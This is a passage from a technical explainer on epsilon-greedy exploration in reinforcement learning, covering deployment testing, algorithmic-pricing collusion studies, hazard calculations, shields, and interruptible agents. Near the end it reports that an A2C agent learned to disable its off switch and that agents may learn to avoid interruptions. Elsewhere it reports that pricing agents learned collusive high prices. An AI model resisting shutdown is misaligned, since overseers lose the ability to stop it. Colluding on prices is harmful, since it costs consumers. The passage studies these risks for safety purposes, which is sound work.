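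Resuming from a saved agent can cause a larger error. The module calculates epsilon from the number of training steps, and it saves that number separately from the network's weights. If a program loads only the weights and starts counting from zero, epsilon returns to its default starting value of 1.0, and the agent acts entirely at random.

The opposite fault occurs when the program turns exploration off without the operator knowing. An agent that relies on a residual epsilon to escape loops will get stuck if the serving code calls the greedy policy. Dopamine reduces the risk of confusion by setting epsilon separately for training and testing, but its default test value is 0.001, so its standard test is not fully greedy.

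The simplest safeguard is to compare each executed action with the highest Q-value in its state and count the steps on which they disagree. The expected share is

ε × (1 − 1/|A|),

provided there are no ties. With four actions, that is 3.75% at an epsilon of 0.05. In a greedy test the count must be zero, and the rule of 3/n applies here too: no disagreements in 3,000 steps put the share below about 0.1%.

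Testers can use the bridge to check the whole test program. With the correct table written by hand, 10,000 episodes at each setting should give a completion rate of 100% at epsilon 0 and within about 0.8 points of 76.6% at epsilon 0.1. A rate near 69.5% at epsilon 0.1 means that the random draw leaves out the greedy action, and 100% at both settings means that exploration is off.

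## Pricing agents and the speed of decay

Testing a frozen agent works well when the task stays the same after training. But if the task includes another agent that is learning, the task changes during training and may change again in deployment. The best-studied example is simulated pricing, where economists want to know whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them. They systematically varied how fast exploration decayed and examined the agents' learned strategies as well as their profits.

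### Two sellers and a grid of decay rates

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products. In each period, both sellers simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, and the cheaper one sells more. Each seller is a Q-learner with its own table of 3,375 entries, covering 15 prices in each of 225 states. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so it shows whether the rival has just undercut the seller.

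Both sellers use the schedule

ε = e^(−βt),

where t counts periods. This is exponential decay from 1 with no floor, and it gives each seller about 1/β random draws in total. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session ended when neither seller's greedy action had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, after between 400,000 and several million periods. (The paper says that epsilon is still 14% after 100,000 periods when β is 10⁻⁵. The formula gives 37%, and 14% is the value for a β of 2 × 10⁻⁵.)

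They measured profit on a scale between two benchmarks:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The competitive profit is what each seller earns when both prices are best responses to each other in a single period. The monopoly profit is what each earns when the two prices maximise their joint profit. In the main version of the task, these profits are 0.223 and 0.338 per period, so a profit gain of 85% means about 44% more profit than under competition.

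Counting random draws understates how much joint decay reduces exploration. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value Calvano and colleagues chose for their detailed analysis, each seller makes about 250,000 random draws, or 74 per table entry, but random exploration alone visits each entry only about 20 times. To reach a given entry at random, both sellers must draw the right prices in one period, and the seller whose table it is must then draw the right price in the next. The chance that all three choices are random is ε³, which decays three times as fast as ε.

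### A task that changes as the rival learns

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan covers one agent in one MDP. For a seller in state s at time t, the expected profit from charging price p is

(1 − εₜ) × π(p, gₜ(s)) + εₜ × mean over q of π(p, q),

where π(p, q) is the profit from charging p when the rival charges q, εₜ is the rival's epsilon, and gₜ(s) is the rival's greedy price. An MDP has fixed rewards and transition probabilities. Here both change over time, because the rival's epsilon falls and its greedy prices change as it learns.

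A smaller version of the task shows how much this matters. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, kept only two prices, the competitive one (low) and the monopoly one (high). A seller's profit per period is then:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Seller charges low | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

While the rival chooses at random, the low price earns 0.295 on average. As the rival's epsilon approaches zero, that average moves to 0.368 if the rival has settled on the high price and to 0.223 if it has settled on the low one. Even a perfect estimate of the low price's value early in training therefore becomes wrong later.

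Watkins and Dayan's proof requires all the cards in their card game to record samples of the same task, but here the older cards come from play against a rival that explored more and preferred other prices. A GLIE schedule would not solve this problem, because it controls only the agent's own actions. (The schedule used here has a finite exploration budget, so it would not meet the theorem's conditions even for a single agent.) The theorem applies again if the rival's table and epsilon stay fixed, since the rival's prices then depend only on the state. Otherwise, there is no guarantee that two Q-learners will converge, or that either will learn a good response to the other.

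Exploration also has a drawback that arises only with multiple agents. When one seller tries random prices, it adds noise to the other seller's data. Calvano and colleagues note that sellers can therefore explore too much, even if nobody cares about profits lost during training.

### High prices at every speed

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole grid. It tended to be highest when the learning rate and β were both low, although lowering either too far reduced it.

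The speed of decay had a clearer effect on whether the sellers responded optimally to each other. Calvano and colleagues froze each seller's final greedy policy and calculated the other seller's true Q-values against it. With a learning rate of 0.15 and β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, both sellers played a best response in the states they visited in 50.5% of sessions. This was much less common at the fastest decay rates. But the average loss relative to the best response was only 0.2% with β at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the same learning rate, and at most 1.2% anywhere on the grid.

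These sellers were therefore close to optimal against the rival they had trained with. Their profits depended little on being exactly optimal. The average profit gain was 85.4% in sessions where both sellers played a best response and 84.9% over all sessions.

With three sellers, the profit gain fell to 64%. The table also grew to about 50,000 entries, so the same β allowed far fewer visits to each entry. When Calvano and colleagues slowed the decay and lowered the learning rate to compensate, the profit gain rose to about 75%, so in this experiment more time to explore did not make the sellers compete harder.

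### The response to a forced price cut

High prices alone do not show that the sellers have learned to collude. Economists usually use "collusion" only for strategies that reward high prices and punish undercutting, so that no seller gains by lowering its price.

The two-price game has a simple strategy of this kind, win-stay, lose-shift. The seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. Suppose both sellers follow it and one undercuts the other once. The undercutting seller gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304. In the next period both charge the low price, which costs that seller 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146, and then both return to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.95, the punishment costs 0.109, more than three times the gain.

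Calvano and colleagues looked for such punishments by forcing one trained seller to cut its price for a single period, then letting both sellers follow their learned policies. The other seller lowered its own price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. For example, when both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival typically responded with a cut of about 13%, to 1.54, and the seller that had undercut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average.

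After small forced cuts, both sellers set even lower prices in the next period before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain if prices are just drifting back to a resting point, but makes sense as a punishment.

### Punishment or a missed opportunity

Abada and Lambin (2023) offer another explanation for high prices. They studied a few Q-learners that buy and sell a storable good, with an application to batteries in electricity markets. These agents also quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could produce such outcomes. On this view, undercutting would be profitable, but the agents stop exploring before they learn this.

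The two-price game shows how this could happen. Suppose each seller ignores past prices and cares only about the current period's profit, so neither can punish the other or fear punishment. Both have come to prefer the high price, and both still value the low price at 0.2229, which is what it earned when both charged it. The low price would now earn 0.3679 against a rival charging the high price. With a learning rate of 0.15, a seller must try the low price ten times before its estimated value rises above the high price's 0.3375 and it becomes the greedy choice. If β is 0.01 and epsilon has already fallen to 0.2, the seller can expect only about 20 more random draws, about half of which will pick the low price. If the sellers come to prefer the high price any later than this, each will probably never discover that undercutting is more profitable.

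*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) develops this argument with a simple model of agents without memory. The agents never learn to compete if exploration falls too quickly, and do not settle on cooperation if exploration stays constant forever. Abada and colleagues also simulated sellers that remember the previous period and choose quantities instead of prices. They let epsilon fall to 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and found less cooperation with more exploration.

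Calvano and colleagues found no such decline when they slowed the decay, but the two experiments changed different things. A higher final epsilon gives the agents more chances to discover a profitable deviation, but each agent also keeps facing a noisier rival. Slower decay towards zero adds exploration without leaving that noise at the end.

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, attributes the high prices to joint decay itself. Each agent first learns the values of its actions while the others are also exploring, and those values can be far from what the actions earn once every agent acts greedily. If all the agents reduce their exploration together, they may never find a deviation that would be profitable for one of them alone. Lambin accepts that prices fall and recover after a forced price cut, but argues that this pattern does not cause the high prices.

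Sellers without memory provide a direct test because they cannot punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues report that these sellers made a modest profit gain, only slightly above what the price grid alone could produce. The grid does not include the exact competitive price, and rounding that price up gives a gain of 12%. Lambin replicated the experiment and reports that sellers without memory also charge prices above the competitive level, but disagrees with Calvano and colleagues about whether the gain is large enough to matter.

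Calvano and colleagues also made the sellers less patient, which should weaken the threat of punishment. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, as their explanation predicts. But the profit gain rose slightly when they lowered the discount factor further. They suspect that lowering it also affects how quickly the sellers learn, so the test does not isolate the effect of punishment.

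The best-response calculation seems to me the most informative evidence here. In the main experiment, sellers could gain only 0.2% on average by switching to the best response to their frozen rival. That fits with punishment, but it does not show how the sellers arrived at high prices. Joint decay could have led them there, and their learned responses to price cuts could then have helped keep prices high.

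The way agents explore may matter as well. Replying to other critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish random from mechanical exploration and maintain that agents that explore at random learn genuine collusion. High prices without punishment also need not be a mistake. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues show that two pricing strategies can be best responses to each other and lead to near-monopoly prices even though neither contains an explicit threat.

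### Too early and too late to learn punishment

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a seller cannot learn to punish undercutting early in training, because its rival is still choosing at random and does not respond to anything. Den Boer and colleagues calculated when this phase ends in the two-price game. With a discount factor of 0.95, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy is a best response to itself only once epsilon is below 0.292. Grim trigger, a harsher strategy that charges the low price forever after any deviation, becomes possible at an epsilon of 0.515.

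If epsilon then falls too fast, the sellers have little time left to find these strategies. When both sellers prefer the low price, they try the high price together only if both draw it at random, which has a probability of ε²/4. The next table gives the expected number of times this happens after epsilon has fallen to 0.292, and the share of den Boer and colleagues' 1,000 runs in which both sellers ended with one of the two punishing strategies.

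| β | Joint random high prices still to come | Runs ending in punishing strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10,700 | 55% |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 1,070 | 54% |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 107 | 46% |
| 10⁻³ | about 11 | 16% |
| 10⁻² | about 1 | 1% |

Slow decay therefore helps sellers learn to punish, but the share of runs in which they learn it levels off at just over half. In a detailed run of the same experiment with β at 10⁻⁴, about 53% of the sessions ended with strategies that were not best responses to each other, and den Boer and colleagues found that a substantial share of the high prices did not come from punishing strategies. Both explanations can be right, but about different runs of the same program.

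They also argue that strategies without punishment can produce the same fall and recovery of prices after a forced cut. Observing how prices respond to a forced cut is therefore weaker evidence than calculating the best response, though the two-price game may exaggerate the problem. A game with 15 prices has far more possible strategies, too many to list.

### Unfamiliar rivals

Sellers that train together also adapt to each other's behavior. To test how much this matters, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of sellers in a similar task with 20 prices, the same decay rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a range of production costs. The average profit gain in training was between 70% and 87%, depending on costs. They then froze the Q-tables, turned exploration off, and paired each seller with one from a different training run. The runs differed only in their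 random seeds, but the average profit gain fell to about zero and did not recover however long the frozen sellers played.

The drop occurred because the sellers faced a different rival while their own policies stayed the same. Epsilon was practically zero both before and after, so this is not a deployment gap in the sense used so far. Testing each seller with its original partner would not have revealed the problem, even with frozen tables and thousands of periods.

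Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test but let the sellers keep learning, with epsilon at zero. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high prices return when learning continued, although they consider the process too slow for real markets.

The collapse happens because the sellers learn very specific responses. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe two pairs that had settled on the same high price. One pair returned to it from any combination of starting prices, while the other could get stuck at other prices. A new pair made up of one seller from each never reached the high price.

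High prices did carry over to new rivals when the sellers could see only their own previous price, in tasks with higher production costs where training had led to high prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues treat this restriction as a way to make collusion robust. But a frozen seller that never sees its rival's price cannot react to being undercut, so its high prices cannot depend on punishing the rival. This fits Abada and Lambin's explanation better than Calvano's.

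### Would competing firms choose these schedules?

In most of these experiments, both sellers start at the same time and use the same schedule, but competing firms would choose their settings separately. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated this choice as a game in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. Two designers each picked a learning rate, a discount factor and a fixed epsilon of up to 0.5, with ten options for each setting. The researchers ran each of the million combinations 40 times for 40,000 periods. A designer's score was the average profit over the whole run, including losses from exploration.

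In the only combination of settings that gave neither designer a reason to change, both chose an epsilon of 0.278, a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22. With seven prices to choose from, a seller at that epsilon departs from its greedy price about 24% of the time. The resulting prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the high, stable prices in earlier work require designers to coordinate their settings, and they count a shared decay schedule as coordination.

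Their claim that decaying exploration is a poor choice for a single firm goes beyond what this experiment tested, since every option on the grid was a fixed value of epsilon. They also scored the options by average profit over the run. A firm that trains its agent offline would have less reason to care about that average, because it loses no profit to random prices during training.

The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* also argues that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit agreement, and that Q-learners learn collusion too slowly for it to matter to a firm. At one price change an hour, a million periods would last 114 years. Faster methods may weaken this second objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that more advanced algorithms can learn much faster to set high prices that are best responses to each other, though only in some runs.

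Other recent work supports the view that Q-learners can, but don't always, learn to punish. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) offers a theory for any number of sellers that remember the last period's prices, and some of the strategies it identifies rely on punishment and reward. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift, but results varied greatly when they faced human sellers, who used many different strategies.

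Anyone training several agents together can run three checks based on this work. The first is to change the decay rate for one agent alone and then for all of them at once, because only the second comparison includes the effect of joint decay. The second is to pair agents from different training runs. Ten two-agent runs give 90 new pairings of a first agent with a second one, but these are not independent because each agent appears in nine of them. The third is to freeze one agent and train a new Q-learner against it, with plenty of exploration. If the new learner earns clearly more than the original partner did, the partner had missed a profitable deviation, and its schedule may have ended exploration too soon.

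## How much random action to leave in a deployed agent

A deployed agent often takes far more steps than it took in testing, and thousands of copies may run at once. A failure that looks very unlikely at any one step can therefore become almost certain over a whole deployment.

### The hazard calculation

Suppose an agent keeps an epsilon of 0.001 and works in states where one of its four actions is harmful, as on the bridge. At each step, it takes the harmful action at random with probability 0.001/4 = 0.00025. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is

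1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 22%.

In general, let h be the share of actions that are harmful, and let N be the number of exposed steps, meaning steps in states where such actions exist. The chance of at least one harmful random action is then

1 − (1 − εh)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−εhN).

The risk depends only on the product εhN, so cutting ε to a tenth allows a run ten times as long at the same risk. The table uses h = 1/4.

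| Epsilon | 1,000 exposed steps | 10,000 exposed steps | 1,000,000 exposed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 22.1% | 91.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 22.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.025% | 0.25% | 22.1% |

N counts the steps of all copies together. If ten copies each take 1,000 exposed steps at an epsilon of 0.001, the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful action is 92%. A thousand copies will take about 250 harmful actions in total. This assumes the copies draw their random numbers independently. If they all start from the same random seed and meet the same situations, the chance of any harmful action falls to 22%, but if one occurs, all thousand copies take it at the same step.

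The formula also gives the largest epsilon that keeps the total risk below a small limit R, which is about R/(hN). If a quarter of the actions are harmful, keeping the risk below 1% over a million exposed steps requires an epsilon of at most about 0.00000004. The agent would then make an average of 0.04 random draws in those million steps, which is too few to learn from. A longer run would not help, because the expected number of random draws in exposed states is limited to about R/h regardless of N.

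The completion rate can be misleading because it treats a fall and an expired time limit as the same failure. In the mixed task, where 20% of episodes start in the loop and the rest on the bridge, an epsilon of 0.05 gives a higher completion rate than an epsilon of zero. But the agent with an epsilon of 0.05 falls in 9.7% of all episodes, while the greedy agent never falls. If a fall destroys a robot and an expired limit wastes a minute, the greedy agent is the better one to deploy.

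A reward function can penalize the fall, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a method for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, raises the same objection to constraints that allow a small average cost. They permit some violations and rest on an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. The paper argues that the limit should be zero when a violation means a damaged robot or a car accident. A limit of zero rules out uniform random draws in any exposed state, however small epsilon is.

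### Exposure depends on the learned route

The number of exposed steps depends on the policy as well as the task. A hundred crossings of the ten-cell bridge contain about 1,000 exposed steps, so an agent with an epsilon of 0.001 has a 22% chance of falling at least once. The same agent cannot fall on the detour. Q-learning favors the bridge because its targets leave out the agent's own random actions, which makes a residual epsilon particularly risky for policies learned this way. Including the deployment epsilon in the training target would not change the choice of route here, because 0.001 is far below the break-even value of about 0.026 and the bridge still has the better average return.

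Ordinary testing is a slow way to find this hazard. At an epsilon of 0.001, the agent has a 78% chance of completing 100 test crossings without a fall. Forcing the mistakes in a simulator is quicker. The tester can place the agent in each state along its greedy route, make it take each alternative action once, and then let it continue greedily. On the bridge, this takes 30 short runs, of which 10 end in a fall and 20 in a completed crossing. This gives an h of 1/4 in every cell, which the tester can put into the hazard formula to find the risk at any epsilon.

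If the environment is random, each forced action needs many repetitions. The method also misses accidents that require two random actions in close succession. With four actions and an epsilon of 0.001, the chance of two particular random draws in a row is about 1 in 16 million at any given step, but the chance of this happening at least once in ten million steps is 46%.

### Tracking a changing environment

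The most common argument for keeping some exploration is that the world changes after training, and an agent that is still learning can use random actions to adapt. If an agent's Q-values are frozen, random actions help only if somebody uses its logs to train the next version.

If the agent keeps learning, it can detect some changes while acting greedily. When its usual route gets worse, the updates lower the values along that route until another action has a higher value. But a greedy agent cannot detect an improvement in something it no longer tries.

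Suppose an unused action has a Q-table entry of 0 but is now worth 2, while the greedy action is worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent has to try the unused action seven times before its entry exceeds 1. At an epsilon of 0.01 with four actions, this takes 2,800 visits to the state on average. If one of the other actions is harmful, the agent draws it just as often, so it also takes about seven harmful actions in that time. Lowering epsilon to 0.001 raises the average to 28,000 visits but leaves the number of harmful actions at about seven.

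A little randomness also doesn't make up for a policy that has learned the wrong thing. Leike and colleagues trained agents to walk past a lake of lava, then tested them with the lake's edge shifted by one cell. Rainbow and A2C averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 in the test, where reaching the goal is worth 50. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. A random action might free an agent stuck at the wall, but it would seldom save one whose greedy policy leads into the lava.

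The alternative is to retrain offline. The copies in service act greedily, while a few supervised copies explore and collect the data that greedy logs lack. A thousand copies with an epsilon of 0.001 make as many random draws as ten copies with an epsilon of 0.1, if every copy takes the same number of steps. The operator can watch ten copies and limit the damage, and can fully test the retrained policy before it replaces the old one. The ten copies will meet fewer kinds of situation than the thousand, so the operator should choose their locations carefully.

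The main weakness of offline retraining is delay. If conditions change every hour and a new version takes a week to train and test, the agent may have to learn while deployed. The operator then needs to decide which actions the agent may try, because a smaller epsilon makes random actions less frequent but doesn't rule out any of them.

### Getting out of loops and coping with missing information

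Residual exploration can also free an agent from a loop, but repairing the policy is better. Until the repair is ready, the agent can limit its random actions to when it is stuck. For example, it can act greedily except in states it has already visited in the same episode, where it chooses an action uniformly at random. On the bridge, the greedy agent never returns to a cell, so it takes no random actions and completes every crossing. In the loop, it returns to its first cell after two steps. From then on, it has a one-in-four chance of taking the exit at each step, so it is practically certain to get out within 100 steps. No fixed epsilon does this well in both tasks. But the rule would be dangerous if the loop ran beside a cliff, and it hides the fault in the Q-table, so the program should record each use of the rule.

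The strongest case for leaving randomness in a deployed agent is when it cannot tell some states apart, because its best memoryless policy may have to be random. Epsilon-greedy is still a poor way to provide that randomness. In the corridor where the agent cannot tell left from right, half of its random actions move it into walls. An epsilon chosen for exploration would also match the amount of randomness the task requires only by chance.

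If the designer cannot give the agent the missing information or some memory, a method that learns action probabilities directly can randomize only where it helps, as A2C did in the friend-or-foe rooms. The deployed agent must then sample from those probabilities, because always picking the most likely action would recreate the deterministic policy that failed.

### Switching epsilon off changes the tested system

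Setting epsilon to zero removes the hazard of random actions, but it replaces the tested policy with a different one, which may get stuck in loops that random actions used to break. It also changes which states the agent visits and how often, so alarm thresholds set for the old policy may no longer be suitable.

The same applies to every other setting that affects the choice of action, including how the program breaks ties and any rule that blocks actions. A team that changes one of them needs to repeat the test with frozen Q-values and restart the count of clean episodes used in the 3/n bound on the failure rate. This matters most in an emergency, so if an operator can switch off exploration during service, the greedy policy should have passed its own test beforehand.

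### Restricting the random draw

If the agent has to explore, the simplest protection is an action mask, a rule that excludes dangerous actions from the random choice. On the bridge, the mask excludes the action that causes a fall and leaves three others. At an epsilon of 0.1, the agent completes every crossing with the mask, compared with 76.6% without it, and takes 10.7 steps on average. Random actions still slow the agent down.

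If the mask covers only the random draw, the greedy choice can still be a dangerous action while the Q-values are wrong. The program must also apply the mask to the maximum in the update. Suppose the entries for the drop start at an optimistic value of 2. Because the agent never tries the drop, these entries never change, and the maximum keeps including them. With γ at 0.95 and a reward of 1 for completing the crossing, bumping into the wall in the tenth cell has a target of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, whereas the last step forward is worth 1, so the agent learns to stay at the wall forever.

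Epsilon can also vary by state, staying positive where the agent can recover from any mistake and dropping to zero where it might not. In the task with two routes, the agent would explore on the detour, where a random action causes at most a delay, but not on the bridge. A random action at the fork might still send it onto the bridge, where it would act greedily and cross safely if its policy there is sound.

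Randomness has similar effects in language-model agents. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much probability the unlikely tokens get. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that a small reasoning model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, fell into repetition in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems when it always took the likeliest token. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops but did not correct the errors behind them, and the answers remained longer than those of the larger model it was trained to imitate. However, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran identical prompts many times and found that the failure rate rose steadily with temperature. Roush, Nguyen and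 colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested coding agents on 100 real software issues. At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule made little difference. At temperature 2, agents built on Qwen3.5-9B resolved none of the issues under rules that admitted many unlikely tokens, but 51 under a rule that kept the set of candidates small. As with the mask on the bridge, the agent could tolerate a lot of randomness if the worst options were excluded.

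### Shields

A mask is harder to write when the danger is more than one step away, as it often is. A car that is going too fast, for example, may already be unable to stop, even though no single action at that moment causes the crash. A shield uses a model of the task to look ahead and block actions after which the agent might no longer be able to stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the approach for learning agents and found that it often improved learning as well. The main drawback of shielding is that somebody must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The paper argues that this is unavoidable if which actions are safe depends on the state.

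*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines a shield with Q-learning and epsilon-greedy exploration. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The program estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. The shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ by acting as safely as possible. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

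Shielding is difficult while the risk estimates are rough. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. If the cautious shield blocks too much, the agent never collects the data that would narrow the range, and the shield stays too strict.

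Collecting those data causes harm when the action is dangerous. One of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues use is based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Estimating a single probability this way at 95% confidence takes about 185 tries to get within ten percentage points of the true value and about 18,400 to get within one. If the action causes harm 10% of the time, 185 tries will include about 18 accidents. Prior knowledge or a simulator is therefore still valuable even with an adaptive shield.

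A limit on the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk either. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues ignores risks the agent has already taken. With θ at 1%, an agent could take an action with a 1% risk in every state it reaches, and after 100 such actions the chance of an accident is 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a widely used kind of probabilistic shield gives no overall guarantee for the same reason. Classical shields do give one, but they block every action that has any chance of leading to harm, which may be most actions in a task with random outcomes.

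Heck and colleagues also prove that if the limit on total risk lies strictly between zero and one, no shield can guarantee that limit and still allow every policy that meets it. Their example has a limit of 50% and two equally likely states, each with one fatal action and one safe action. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the states stays within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always dies. The shield's decision can depend only on the state that occurs, not on what the agent would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the fatal action in at least one state, which also blocks an agent that takes the fatal action only in that state and so was within the limit. They therefore construct shields that always respect the limit and become more permissive as they process more logged behaviour, though they may need large logs.

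*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to contradict this theorem. It describes a shield for tasks with uncertain probabilities that admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. Both results can be correct only if their definitions of a shield or a safe policy differ, so a practitioner who relies on either guarantee should check what it covers.

The hazard formula can be used to estimate roughly how much an imperfect shield reduces risk. If the shield catches 99% of the harmful draws, h falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. An agent with an epsilon of 0.001 then has a 0.25% chance of an accident in 1,000 exposed steps and a 22% chance in 100,000. A fleet that takes a million exposed steps a day would still have two or three accidents a day.

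### Learning without first-hand experience of the danger

Standard exploration does not protect the agent while it learns. Leike and colleagues tested this with island navigation, a task in which a robot must reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. Rainbow and A2C both learned to solve the task, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. The environment reports the distance to the nearest water at every step, but neither algorithm has a way to use that information as a constraint.

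The final policies look fine because the accidents happened during training. Those accidents do no damage in a simulator, but with real robots they would have destroyed more than 100 machines. Lowering epsilon would not have been enough to prevent this, since the greedy action can also lead into the water early in training.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SOOPER that moves the risky part of learning into a model. It starts from a cautious policy, such as one trained in a simulator, that is safe but not very good. While the agent acts in the real world, SOOPER keeps a running total of safety costs. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes that action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the sum reaches the allowed budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

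Meanwhile, the agent practises in a learned model of the environment, where it can try dangerous behaviour without consequences. A practice run ends when the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can do better safely. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain, so it explores where it can learn something, unlike an agent that draws actions uniformly.

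SOOPER stayed within its safety budget throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER again stayed within its safety budget throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy, averaged over five runs.

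The proof behind the method assumes that the cautious policy is safe from the start, that the model's error estimates are reliable, and that there are known limits on how abruptly the environment responds to small changes. It bounds only the expected total cost, so it does not guarantee that the agent will never enter a particular state. Wendl and colleagues leave that stricter guarantee to future work, along with learning in one continuous run without resets, which is how many deployed agents operate.

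*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives another guarantee that depends on the length of the run. Its algorithm explores by slightly altering a whole policy instead of single actions. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the algorithm tries in T rounds satisfies the constraints, where δ is a failure probability set in advance. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 rounds needs a δ of 0.00001. A longer run needs a smaller δ for the same guarantee, just as it needs a smaller epsilon in the hazard formula.

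These methods offer far more than a reduced epsilon does, but each relies on a model, a safe fallback or assumptions about the environment. *SB-TRPO* reports that the amount of violation that methods in its field need before they make progress still ranges from well below 1 on some standard tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks.

### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

An operator may want to stop an agent or take over its controls while it is still learning. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it might learn to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns more by fetching boxes from outside than by sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to go out.

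A small task with a discount factor of 0.5 illustrates the problem. One route earns 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator may force an action worth 0. The other earns 0.9 per step and avoids that state. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first route is worth less than 1.75, and an agent that takes the interruptions into account prefers the second.

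Q-learning does not account for interruptions, because its targets do not depend on changes to the agent's actions. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns to do. They prove that Q-learning has this property under the usual convergence conditions and that ordinary Sarsa does not, although a small change to Sarsa's target makes it safely interruptible.

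Leike and colleagues found the predicted behaviour in a grid task with an off switch. A2C learned to press a button that disabled the switch, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, but only when its updates used the action actually carried out rather than the one it had proposed. This indifference is not always desirable, since it also leads Q-learning to drink the whisky.

The result depends on continued exploration, and Langlois and Everitt point out that epsilon-greedy does not guarantee this when something overrides the agent's choices. To maintain exploration, Orseau and Armstrong let epsilon fall slowly, for example as 1/√n(s), and cap the probability that an interruption takes effect at 1 − 1/√n(s). The agent then explores without interruption with probability at least 1/n(s) at each visit, and these probabilities sum to infinity.

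Under this cap, the stop button has to fail 10% of the time at the hundredth visit to a state, when epsilon is 0.1, and 1% of the time at the ten-thousandth, when epsilon is 0.01. Few operators would accept even the lower rate in an emergency stop. The cap matters only in states where the operator would otherwise interrupt every visit, and there it may be wiser to give up the convergence guarantee than to accept a button that sometimes fails.

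An agent that no longer learns avoids the dilemma. Orseau and Armstrong note that an operator can interrupt a policy that has converged to the optimum without affecting what it has learned. Their result therefore favors Q-learning over Sarsa for an agent that learns under supervision, but it doesn't justify leaving random actions in an agent that has stopped learning.

### A procedure for choosing the deployed epsilon

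1. Establish whether anything will learn from the random actions. If the Q-values are frozen and nobody will use the logs, a changing environment is no reason to explore.
2. Test the frozen agent at an epsilon of zero and at the values under consideration. If the greedy policy is good enough in every group of start states, deploy it without random actions.
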